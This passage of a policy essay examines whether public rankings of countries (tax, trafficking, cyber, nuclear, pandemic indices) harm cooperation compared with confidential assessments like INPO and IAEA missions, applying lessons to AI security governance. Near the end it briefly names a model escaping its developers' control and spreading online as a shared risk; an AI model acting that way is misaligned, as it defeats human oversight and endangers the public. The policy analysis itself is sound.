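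The European Union repeated the most provocative feature of the OECD's list by screening only non-members for its own list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions. The EU list, published in December 2017, named 17 jurisdictions, including Barbados, Panama and South Korea. Critics argued that Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands would have failed some of the same tests, and in 2021 the European Parliament called for the EU to screen its members too.

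Omitting the member states made the list look unfair, but eight of the 17 governments on it still got off within two months by promising changes. These promises are weak evidence of what happened to tax avoidance, but they show that a government can resent a list as hypocritical and still make concessions to get off it, at least when the ranker controls access to a large market.

### Reactions to the 2026 trafficking report

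North Korea reacted most strongly to the American trafficking report of October 2026. Within two days, its foreign ministry called the report a political provocation and an attempt to overthrow the country's social system, according to Ukrinform's *КНДР пригрозила США жорсткими заходами через доповідь про торгівлю людьми* (2026). The ministry threatened the toughest possible response and cited American policy as a reason to build up the armed forces.

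The threat is weak evidence that grading damages cooperation. North Korea had hardly any cooperation with the United States to withdraw, and it was building up its weapons long before this report. It did take part in the UN's human rights review, where it can criticise other governments as well as hear their criticism. This may mean that it objects less to mutual scrutiny, though it also loses very little by taking part in the UN review.

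Cuba, also in Tier 3, responded more mildly. Its foreign minister called the report "unilateral" and "deceptive", Nunez reported. He objected in particular to its claims about Cuba's medical missions abroad, which the State Department treats as forced labour. The number of Cubans working abroad under government programmes fell from about 24,000 at the start of 2025 to 18,000 a year later, after the United States applied pressure and four host countries ended their agreements. If the grade contributed to this fall, it did so by influencing the host countries rather than Cuba's government.

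The State Department accuses both countries, along with China and nine others, of a "policy or pattern" of trafficking by the state. That is a harsher charge than neglecting to catch traffickers, and it makes it harder for a government to accept the criticism and take credit for improving.

webindia123 reported no Chinese reply to the 2026 grade, but it did report something that matters more for cooperation. China had failed to supply complete data on trafficking for the ninth year in a row, and had not reported identifying a single victim.

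The nine-year gap began with the 2018 report, the year after the State Department returned China to Tier 3. That timing is consistent with China having stopped helping because of the bad grade, but also with other explanations. A trade war between China and the United States began in 2018, and some Chinese ministries may not collect the figures that the State Department wants. Comparing China with countries that stayed on the watch list in 2017 would help to separate these explanations, particularly if those countries' relations with Washington had also worsened.

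### How often do governments stop cooperating?

The UN review has some clearer cases of lost cooperation. Lane (2026) challenges the common claim that every state takes part, and distinguishes governments that fail to cooperate with the review from those that withdraw. Israel did not attend its review in January 2013 but returned that October. The United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

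Both governments objected mainly to the body that runs the review, the UN Human Rights Council, which they accused of bias. The review doesn't grade or rank countries, so these cases suggest that a state may leave because it distrusts the body that judges it, even without a grade to object to. Such cases are rare. Terman and Voeten report that every UN member took part in the first round, from 2008 to 2011, so most governments put up with public criticism from their peers at least once.

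Counting refusals will miss some of the damage, because the threat of retaliation can stop criticism before anyone publishes it. After foreign governments criticised Saudi Arabia over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, it threatened the United States with economic retaliation, according to Public Seminar. The same article suggests that many Muslim countries have kept quiet about China's treatment of the Uighurs for fear of reprisals. A ranker that depends on a powerful country may quietly raise that country's grade, as World Bank staff did for China, which leaves the country no reason to protest.

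None of these experiments or UN studies measured whether governments gave foreigners less data or access after a bad public grade. The fear that grading would damage cooperation on AI safety is therefore plausible but largely untested. The evidence against this fear is also indirect. It comes mostly from subjects like trafficking and tax, where a government has less to hide from a military rival than it would with AI.

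Kelley and Simmons defend rankings by arguing that governments wouldn't complain about a grade that didn't matter. ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* similarly argues that Beijing works hard to suppress foreign criticism because that criticism undermines its claim to be widely respected.

This reply is right that complaints show a grade does a government some harm. But the government can reduce that harm by reforming, by lobbying the ranker, or by hiding information the ranker wants. Small states' complaints about the tax haven list, for example, led the OECD to change its criteria. According to Snyder, Kelley and Simmons's later work gives strong evidence that officials feel shamed, or are at least "highly annoyed", but less clear evidence that rankings put strong social pressure on states that break the rules.

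A government's complaints also don't reliably show what it has stopped sharing. North Korea issued a furious statement about a report but had little cooperation on it to withdraw, while China left gaps in its data for nine years.

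## What did public indices of cyber, nuclear and pandemic security show?

The closest precedents for ranking countries on AI security are three public indices, one each for cybersecurity, nuclear security and epidemic readiness. In each field, as in AI security, an attacker could exploit a published weakness. Most governments supply evidence for the cybersecurity index, and many have checked the data in the nuclear one. But all three indices base much of their scores on laws, plans and institutions. In the first months of COVID-19, countries with high scores for epidemic readiness tended to report more deaths than those with low scores.

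### The cybersecurity index

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has published the Global Cybersecurity Index since 2015. The fifth edition, ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), covers 194 countries. A country can earn up to 20 points in each of five areas: laws, technical bodies such as emergency response teams, national strategies and agencies, training, and cooperation. For each question, ITU gives full marks if a measure exists, half marks if it exists in part, and no marks if it doesn't exist.

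Governments provide most of the evidence for ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index. The number that returned its questionnaire rose from 99 for the first edition to 152 for the fifth, with a dip to 120 for the third, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). ITU's staff research the remaining countries and give no marks where they find no evidence, so a government that does not respond still gets a score, probably a lower one. The response shows that most governments will answer questions about their cyber defences even though a public grade follows, but filling in a form is a much smaller act of cooperation than admitting inspectors.

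Governments also influence how much weight ITU gives each question. About 90% of the 140 experts whom ITU consulted on the weights worked for governments. ITU didn't tell countries the weights while they were answering, which made it harder for them to concentrate on the questions that counted most.

Because ITU adds the scores for the five areas, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In an extreme case, a country with full marks for laws, strategies, training and cooperation but no technical capacity would score 80 out of 100, well above the world average of 65.7.

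The average score rose by 27% between the fourth and fifth editions, and the number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 107 to 132. ITU reports that some governments now build its measures into their national plans, so the index probably has some effect on what ministries do. The size of that effect is hard to judge because ITU changes its questions between editions and also helps countries write strategies and set up response teams, and because governments had their own reasons to act as ransomware attacks spread. Many of the strategies are also incomplete. Only 85 of the 132 cover critical infrastructure, include an action plan, involve the organisations affected and provide for regular revision.

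ITU gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement about the index. On average, countries do best on laws, and 177 countries have, or are preparing, at least one regulation on data protection, privacy or breach reporting. Yet ITU reports that between 1% and 4.6% of email services use the recommended form of encryption, depending on the region.

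Comparing scores with the number of attacks would not show whether the index works, because good monitoring finds more attacks and because attacks can lead to better scores. In August 2026, a separate ranking by Estonia's e-Governance Academy put Albania first and Czechia second, ahead of Germany and the United States. Euronews' *Which countries have the best cyber security?* (2026) explained that a major attack often forces a government to overhaul its whole system, and that small states find this easier to coordinate. A better test would compare how much damage countries with different scores later suffered from the same kind of attack.

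### Why ITU replaced ranks with tiers

The first four editions of ITU's index ranked countries individually. In 2022 ITU's member governments told it to use tiers instead. They said in their resolution, *Mechanisms for enhancing cooperation on cybersecurity, including countering and combating spam* (2022), that tiers would "more accurately reflect the development of cybersecurity" in each country.

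ITU later added that the differences between scores can be very small, that the scores contain errors, and that tiers give each country a group of peers to compare itself with. In the same year the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, complained in its *Proposals for the revision of resolution 130* (2022) that developing countries had trouble interpreting the results. The stated reasons did not include reducing rivalry, although some diplomats may have had it in mind.

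ITU's expert group met six times and proposed two ways to draw the lines. ITU's management chose fixed scores over fixed shares of countries.

| Tier | ITU's name for it | Score needed (adopted) | Share of countries (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-modelling | 95 to 100 | Top 10% |
| 2 | Advancing | 85 to under 95 | Next 20% |
| 3 | Establishing | 55 to under 85 | Next 25% |
| 4 | Evolving | 20 to under 55 | Next 25% |
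| 5 | Building | Under 20 | Last 20% |

The choice strongly affects rivalry. With fixed shares, about 19 of the 194 countries could be in Tier 1, and a country could enter only if another dropped out. A government could improve its defences and still fall a tier because others had improved faster, which the experts thought might discourage it. With fixed scores, one country can move up without pushing another down. The drawback is that the top tier fills up. It held 46 countries in 2024, and would have held 30 in the previous edition if ITU had used the same score thresholds.

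Fixed tiers should therefore cause less rivalry than ranks, but no study appears to have tested this. Participation hardly changed, with 150 questionnaires for the last ranked edition and 152 for the first tiered one. Some of the press still treated the results as a ranking. OrissaPost, an Indian newspaper, reported that India had "jumped" to Tier 1 and "topped the chart", although 45 other countries were in the same tier. The American trafficking report has used tiers from the start, and governments still attack it furiously, so sharing a grade doesn't stop a government from resenting it.

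Even after ITU's change, anyone can rank the countries, because ITU still publishes every country's score. It says only that it doesn't endorse such rankings. Small differences can also still separate countries. Those with 94.9 and 95.1 points are in different tiers, even though an error in one answer could account for the gap.

The sixth edition will keep the tiers. ITU planned to collect data from August to December 2026 and publish in late 2027, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026). Researchers could then compare complaints and press coverage across two ranked and two tiered editions, which would be better evidence than anything available now.

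### Ranking nuclear security from public documents

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, has published its Nuclear Security Index with the research arm of the Economist Group since 2012. The 2023 edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World*, assesses how well countries protect highly enriched uranium and plutonium from theft, and nuclear facilities from sabotage. It contains three rankings. The first covers the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, and the second grades 154 others on their support for global nuclear security efforts. The third covers 46 countries and Taiwan, where sabotage of a nuclear facility could release dangerous amounts of radiation.

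The researchers work from laws, official reports, websites, news coverage and interviews with experts. A government therefore can't avoid a grade by refusing to help, but it can correct mistakes. Before the first edition, NTI offered briefings to all 32 countries that then had weapons-usable material. More than half of them checked the data, most of which came from public sources, but a large minority did not. For the fourth edition, NTI gave governments six to eight weeks to review the information about them.

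Public documents can show whether a law requires a nuclear plant to vet its guards, but not how the guards would respond to a break-in. Experts have a better chance of judging that on the confidential missions that governments can request from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government that keeps its security rules secret may also score lower than one that publishes them, because the ranker can't easily tell secrecy from neglect. An AI security index that relied on public sources would have the same problem with a government that classified its rules for protecting model weights.

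IDSA, a New Delhi think tank funded by India's defence ministry, publicly questioned the index's objectivity. NTI replied by citing its international panel of experts and the Economist group's 900 or more analysts. IDSA's *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security* responded that NTI had offered a brand name in answer to a question about objectivity. This dispute was about NTI's standing, and it isn't evidence that the Indian government cooperated less on nuclear security afterwards.

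The most impressive change after the first edition was the removal of nuclear material. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* reports that Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam got rid of all or most of their weapons-usable material by the second edition, in January 2014. That cut the number of countries with at least a kilogram from 32 to 25. Removing material is a far better indicator of improved security than passing a new law, because it leaves little or nothing to steal.

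But the index probably deserves little of the credit. World leaders had been making promises of this kind at Nuclear Security Summits since 2010, and Ukraine made its promise that year, two years before NTI's first ranking. Shipping out uranium also takes long preparation. The index may have helped by giving governments public recognition for completing the removals. NTI notes that Finland cited its scores in its progress report to the 2016 summit, though this mainly shows that governments like to publicise good scores.

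### The pandemic ranking and COVID-19

NTI also helped produce the Global Health Security Index, with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It came out in October 2019, about two months before the world heard of COVID-19. The researchers used public information to score 195 countries in six categories: outbreak prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and overall vulnerability. The United States ranked first and Britain second.

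Both countries then had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world, and researchers began to check whether the scores had any predictive value. They mostly used a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. If better-prepared countries lost fewer people, the correlation between scores and deaths per person should be clearly negative.

The Global Health Security Index did not predict how well countries handled COVID-19, at least at first. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with deaths per million up to July 1, 2020, and found a weak correlation of 0.31, with higher scores going with more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, a 2020 study of the mostly rich members of the OECD, reached the conclusion in its title. Two years later, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether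 highly developed countries fared worse* reported that the index had failed most of the published tests.

These early tests of the index were not very fair. Countries with high scores tended to be rich, and rich countries have older populations, more international travellers and better records of causes of death. Each of these would raise recorded deaths even if the preparations had worked.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tried a narrower comparison of the major EU countries and Britain, and followed it over time:

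- Early in the pandemic: r = 0.52, so countries with higher scores had more deaths per person
- End of 2020: no correlation
- July 2021: r = −0.55, so countries with higher scores had fewer

Squaring the last figure gives about 0.30, so the scores could account for about 30% of the variation in death rates among these countries. That is a respectable share, but the correlation reversed over time, so a researcher could have supported either side by choosing the date. The group of countries is also small and limited to one region. The reversal may mean that the benefits of preparation took time to appear, or that the virus hit western Europe first and countries further east later.

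The index's developers argued that it measures a country's capacities and can't predict whether its leaders will use them. They also noted that the United States had scored badly on access to health care and public confidence in government. This defence is reasonable for the data but weaker for the ranking. If a country's response depends so much on its leaders, it is misleading to tell the public that one country is the best prepared in the world. A single overall rank also hides the weaknesses the developers mentioned. They kept the ranking, and the 2021 edition again put the United States first.

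Expert visits don't necessarily solve the problem. In a Joint External Evaluation, organised through the World Health Organization, outside specialists visit a country that has volunteered and review its preparations with officials. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.82 between the scores from these visits and those of the desk-based index. The visit scores did no better at predicting deaths (r = 0.37). Both methods assessed what countries had in place before the emergency. A country's rules for testing AI models and its plan for handling accidents might similarly be a poor guide to what its officials would do in the first two days after an accident.

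These studies test whether the scores predicted deaths, not whether the ranking led any government to prepare better. The first edition had almost no time to influence governments before COVID-19 began, and the pandemic then gave every government a much stronger reason to prepare.

### Could a published score help an attacker?

If a grade is detailed enough for a ministry to see what to fix, an attacker might also use it to find weaknesses. The three indices limit this risk in two ways.

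ITU collects documents that governments wouldn't want to publish, and only its own team and consultants can see them. It publishes each country's overall score and its scores in the five areas, but gives its figures for weak email encryption by region so they don't single out a country. The nuclear and pandemic indices rely on public information, so in principle they reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't already find. They may still save the attacker some work by collecting scattered facts in one place.

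How much a score helps an attacker depends on the subject. A hacker learns very little from a country's low technical score in ITU's index, because free software can scan the country's networks for specific faults. A thief can't scan a nuclear store this way, so even a general hint of weak protection is more useful. Nobody has shown that attackers have used any of these indices to choose a target, but attackers who had done so would be unlikely to disclose it.

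AI security is closer to the nuclear case. A national cybersecurity score averages over thousands of organisations, so it doesn't show which ones are weak. Only a few companies hold the weights of the most capable models, and most countries have no such company. If a country had two, a low national score for protecting weights would point to weak security at those two companies, even if the ranker withheld the details.

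Keeping the evidence secret also makes the grades harder to trust. ITU's rules don't let governments see or dispute each other's documents, and outside researchers can't check whether ITU graded two countries the same way. Small adjustments like those the World Bank's staff made for China would be even harder to notice in an index whose evidence is secret.

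## What does confidential assessment achieve that publication does not?

The main advantage of confidential assessment is access. A government that would never let foreigners publish the weak points of a nuclear site may still invite them to inspect it if the report stays secret. That secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government then fixes what the inspectors found. The most convincing success is among American nuclear power companies, which had an unusually strong reason to police one another after 1979 because a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

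### How publicity can spread a violation

Publicity is supposed to put pressure on a state that breaks a rule. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2014) argues that publicity can also lead other states to break the rule. In what the paper calls the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns how many others are cheating may conclude that cheating would harm its reputation less than it had assumed. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a rival has gained a dangerous advantage and breaks the rule to protect itself.

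Their model has a state that breaks a rule, a neighbour that might do the same, and an enforcer that knows about the violation when the neighbour doesn't. Suppose the rule forbids nuclear weapons. A weapon is worth 3 points to the neighbour whether or not the first state has one, plus 4 more as a defence if it does. Breaking the rule loses the neighbour 5 points.

- If the neighbour knows that its rival has a weapon, it gains 3 + 4 = 7 and pays 5, so it builds one.
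- If it thinks there is only a probability p that its rival has one, it expects to gain 3 + 4p. This is less than 5 as long as p is below one half, so it holds back.

The enforcer can therefore keep the neighbour complying by staying silent, as long as the neighbour isn't too suspicious. But if exposure would make the violator give up its weapon, the enforcer does better to reveal the violation, because that removes the threat. It should also reveal the violation when no other country is likely to copy it, since a cover-up can be embarrassing if discovered.

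Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with 13 nuclear weapons programmes that American intelligence detected after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They used declassified documents to judge what American officials expected and whether those officials kept their knowledge to themselves.

| | Officials expected the country to give way | Officials did not expect it to |
|---|---|---|
| High risk that others would follow | Revealed: North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
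| Low risk that others would follow | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Argentina, Brazil |

By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and President Nixon's government agreed with Israel to keep the matter quiet. South Korea also had a nuclear weapons programme, but it depended on American protection, and American officials expected it to back down. They quietly spoke to its potential suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers, and South Korea suspended the programme in 1976.

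All 13 cases fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence against public rankings than they appear. Carnegie and Carson count a violation as revealed even if Washington told only other governments, so some of these cases are closer to private diplomacy than to publication. The documents also show what officials feared would happen, and those fears may have been wrong. The *New York Times* reported on Israel's arsenal in 1970, and the treaty kept gaining members. Either official silence was enough to protect the treaty, or the officials had exaggerated the danger.

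Silence also becomes less useful once other states suspect that the enforcer hides some violations. Hearing of no violations then no longer reassures them, which raises p in the example.

Both mechanisms could apply to AI. If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, a public list showing that half of the governments had broken the limit might persuade the rest to abandon it. A list naming only China or only the United States could do the same.

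### Giving secrets to an international body

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) considers cases in which a state gives its evidence of a violation to an international organization in confidence. This kind of secrecy is more useful than hiding the violation from everyone, which leaves nobody to correct it.

A government with proof that another state is breaking a rule may want to publish it, but doing so would reveal how the government spies. This problem has been called a disclosure dilemma. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs that its drones had taken of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see and sent people back to destroy the graves. Companies face a similar problem when the best evidence for a trade complaint is in their own accounts. Cutting out the sensitive parts doesn't help much, because other states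 then have less reason to believe what is left.

States can share evidence without making it public if an organization receives it privately, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. The organization needs secure storage, strict limits on who sees what, and a reputation for not leaking, which takes years to earn. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal set up procedures of this kind, and American intelligence then helped its prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the international organizations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for keeping information confidential.

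Carnegie and Carson's main test of the theory, in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The theory most directly predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War, and around the same time the end of the Cold War made it easier for the great powers to act together.

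The drawback of sharing intelligence is that well-informed states can choose what the organization looks at. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than anyone else does, and the agency has examined American adversaries such as Iran more closely than partners such as Pakistan. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both sides but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements. An AI safety body would probably need shared intelligence too, since American and Chinese spies may know more about each other's laboratories than any inspector could learn from public documents.

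### Private grades at American nuclear plants

In these cases one state supplies evidence against another. But preventing accidents usually requires people to reveal their own mistakes, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tries to get American nuclear companies to do this.

The companies founded INPO in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's methods in detail, because the commission wondered whether oil companies could copy them.

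At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and spent two more on site, watching operators at work and in simulators. They avoided checklists, which encourage people to do only enough to satisfy the inspector.

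INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them every grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the companies whose plants had earned a 1, without naming the others. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggered a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

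Like a public tier, the private grade compares plants and embarrasses whoever is near the bottom. But its audience is small, understands reactors and has an interest in helping. Other companies sometimes lend staff to a weak plant. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear units, but "less so" at two of his coal units, according to Claims Journal (2010).

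Insurance gives companies a financial reason, besides embarrassment, to improve their ratings. They insure their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can see the ratings and charges less for the best sites. It also requires them to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, so a company that left INPO would risk losing its cover. INPO has persuaded companies to shut plants or delay starting them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

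The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), knows part of what INPO finds. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that the NRC's resident inspectors at the time had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO told GAO that publication would make companies less candid and more protective of their reputations, so they would aim for the legal minimum. This is plausible, and a federal court accepted in 1990 that the NRC would work less well if it couldn't keep INPO's safety notices confidential. But INPO had an interest in secrecy, and it never tested its prediction by publishing its reports.

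The industry's safety record did improve. By the time of the oil spill, plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT model linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of better equipment and stricter regulation after Three Mile Island, especially because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, leaving no comparison group.

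INPO now also collects the same performance data from every station continuously. Its head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, said in an interview that just under 70% of stations needed only INPO's lightest level of attention, and that the industry had beaten its target for reducing serious events every year since 2020 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Outsiders cannot check how individual stations contributed to these figures.

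### When a private warning fails

INPO's best-known success took more than three years. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. By 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs. The case gave INPO a reputation for toughness, but the company gave way to its private pressure only after the NRC had used its legal powers to close the plant.

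Bank supervisors have had a similar problem, and they keep most of their findings secret because publishing them could cause the failures they want to prevent. Carnegie and Carson point out that depositors might rush to withdraw their money if a supervisor published the details of a bank's bad loans. American examiners grade each bank from 1 to 5 and tell only the bank its grade. A poor grade can still raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from buying other banks.

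When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they knew. Depositors weren't allowed to see the warnings. If they had seen them, they might have put pressure on the bank sooner, but they might also have withdrawn their money sooner.

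Supervisors do publish some stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published results for the 19 largest American bank groups and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Publication helped calm investors, partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. European supervisors published results in July 2010, and only seven of 91 banks failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks.

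Publishing the results of the American bank tests helped because the tests were believable and the banks that did badly could get help. A government that announces that an AI company has failed a security test would need a similar plan to help the company. Otherwise, the announcement would mainly help thieves find the fault before the company repairs it.

### Inviting foreigners to inspect nuclear security

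The IAEA's physical protection missions come closest to what a confidential check on AI security might look like. Since the mid-1990s, governments have been able to invite foreign experts to review how they protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* lists five subjects a mission can cover, including transport and computer security. A small team typically visits for ten days to two weeks.

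The host government receives a strictly confidential report with recommendations and faces no penalty for ignoring them. Even so, governments have kept inviting missions. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA ran about five a year from 2005 to 2010, and that a visit to Zambia was the hundredth mission.

These missions are good evidence that secrecy helps assessors gain access, but little evidence that countries become more secure. Because the reports are secret, outsiders can't count how many recommendations a government carried out. A government can also take credit for openness by announcing that it hosted a mission, even if it fixes nothing. The Stanley Center's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) proposed making the missions a general and lasting system and linking them to national checks on whether operators comply with their licences. That link would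 help because a national regulator, unlike a visiting team, can order repairs.

To share some lessons without exposing anyone's weaknesses, the IAEA has collected good practices from the first hundred missions for other countries to copy. INPO shares lessons from mistakes by sending its members accounts of accidents with the plant's name removed.

### What happened when assessors began to publish

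Civil aviation allows a rare comparison over time because its assessors first kept their reports confidential and later made results public. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began compulsory audits of how its members oversee air safety in 1999. At first only the audited government received the full report, while other governments got a summary. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make results public by March 2008.

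Governments continued to admit the auditors after that, which suggests that publication doesn't always end cooperation. But refusing an audit would put a country's airlines at risk of losing access to foreign airports, so these governments had much less freedom to refuse than a government deciding whether to invite AI testers would have.

In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers within a few months. ICAO issued a public warning that June and removed it in October 2017, after Thailand re-examined its airlines. The first restrictions came before the public warning, so telling other regulators may have put more pressure on Thailand than telling passengers.

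Fatal accidents had been getting rarer for decades before 2008 and continued to afterwards, and ICAO also changed its audit methods, so it would be wrong to credit publication with making flying safer overall. A better test would be whether governments fixed the faults that auditors found more quickly once publication began.

Aviation still keeps some information confidential. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally doesn't punish them for an honest mistake that they report promptly. These protected reports can coexist with public audits of governments because the two serve different purposes. An AI scheme could similarly publish whether a country has a working inspection system while protecting engineers who report that a model did something alarming.

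The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations, which began in 2016, combine voluntary visits with published reports that score a country's readiness for epidemics from 1 to 5. There is no penalty for refusing or for a low score, and more than 100 countries have taken part, so publication evidently didn't deter most countries. Some had a reason to admit weaknesses, because a low score can support a request for foreign aid. Although assessors visited these countries, the resulting scores were no better than the desk-based index's at predicting deaths early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

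### The risk of relying on a private assessor

A confidential assessor can weaken the public regulator beside it. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine management at ten nuclear plants, but from 1982 it sent them to only three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In the mid-1980s it also left much of the assessment of plant management to INPO, according to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the temptation to do so remains. Camacho reported in April 2026 that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, had justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

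The public also learns less. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC dropped a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The NRC issued about 180 notices in that period, so it withheld roughly 6% of those it would otherwise have published. Plant operators had the information they needed, and companies' reports of individual events remained public, but nobody outside the industry could easily learn that the NRC thought a problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

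Another risk is capture, in which an assessor comes to serve the companies it assesses. INPO's members fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial under this arrangement and has criticized some of its inspections as too lenient. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO can be strict with a member, but outsiders know about it only because the dispute became public. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

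The oil spill commission reached a similar view and cited a cautionary example from finance. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market. The programme lacked the backing of a strong regulator, which INPO had in the NRC.

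These drawbacks are a reason to limit secrecy, as the FATF does when it gives a country a year to improve in private before considering it for a list. They also apply to the outside assessors who now work inside some AI companies, since an assessor who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticize it.

### Who shares the cost of an accident?

INPO's success depended on the companies' belief that they would all suffer if one of them failed. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the industry's reform, takes its title from this idea. The companies had kept largely to themselves before Three Mile Island, but they learned from the accident that the public would judge them together. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 reinforced the lesson. Plans for new American reactors stalled and Germany went on to close its nuclear plants, although neither country's companies had done anything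 wrong.

This gave each chief executive a selfish reason to expose a weak plant to the other companies and help repair it, and a strong reason to keep the problem out of the newspapers. It also helped that there were only 26 companies, that they ran reactors of a few well-known designs, and that most of them didn't compete for the same customers. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because their industry is more fragmented and they guard their drilling methods from competitors.

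It is not yet clear whether a shared risk is enough by itself to make new reactor companies cooperate. An accident at one of them would hurt the whole industry, but only one of nine companies in a US government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. Place told Gallier that these companies want to protect their designs, and that INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements so that they could talk at all.

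The leading AI companies look more like these start-ups than like the old utilities. They compete for the same customers and investors, their training methods are valuable secrets, and a small failure at one company may send its customers to another. There are few of them, they use similar methods, and a disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules or public anger on the rest, so they share an interest in preventing catastrophes. But they have a much weaker interest in telling each other about everyday faults that might give early warning of a catastrophe.

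The United States and China would both suffer if someone used a Chinese or American model to make a dangerous virus, or if a model escaped its developers' control and spread across the internet. Both could therefore benefit from sharing information about these dangers confidentially. But neither has much reason to help the other protect its model weights from theft, and each may hope to steal the other's. Countries without leading AI companies would also suffer from a major accident, but they have little private information to offer in return for being included.

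Nuclear power gives some hope that rivals can manage such an exchange. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators around the world created an association modelled partly on INPO. Its Atlanta centre works with some Chinese plants, and staff from the centre visit the advanced reactor at Shidao Bay in eastern China several times a year. The association is also setting up a centre in Shanghai. Several power companies moved from its Moscow centre to the Paris one because of the war in Ukraine, but they stayed in the association.

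## What happened when countries were ranked or tiered on AI?

Several groups rank countries on AI, and the US government has sorted countries into tiers and published tests of Chinese models. Governments have advertised their good ranks, but there is no clear case of a government changing a policy to improve its rank. The US tiers annoyed allies and lasted four months. The tests of Chinese models did not stop Washington and Beijing from starting talks on AI safety, though nobody can say how the talks would have gone without the tests.

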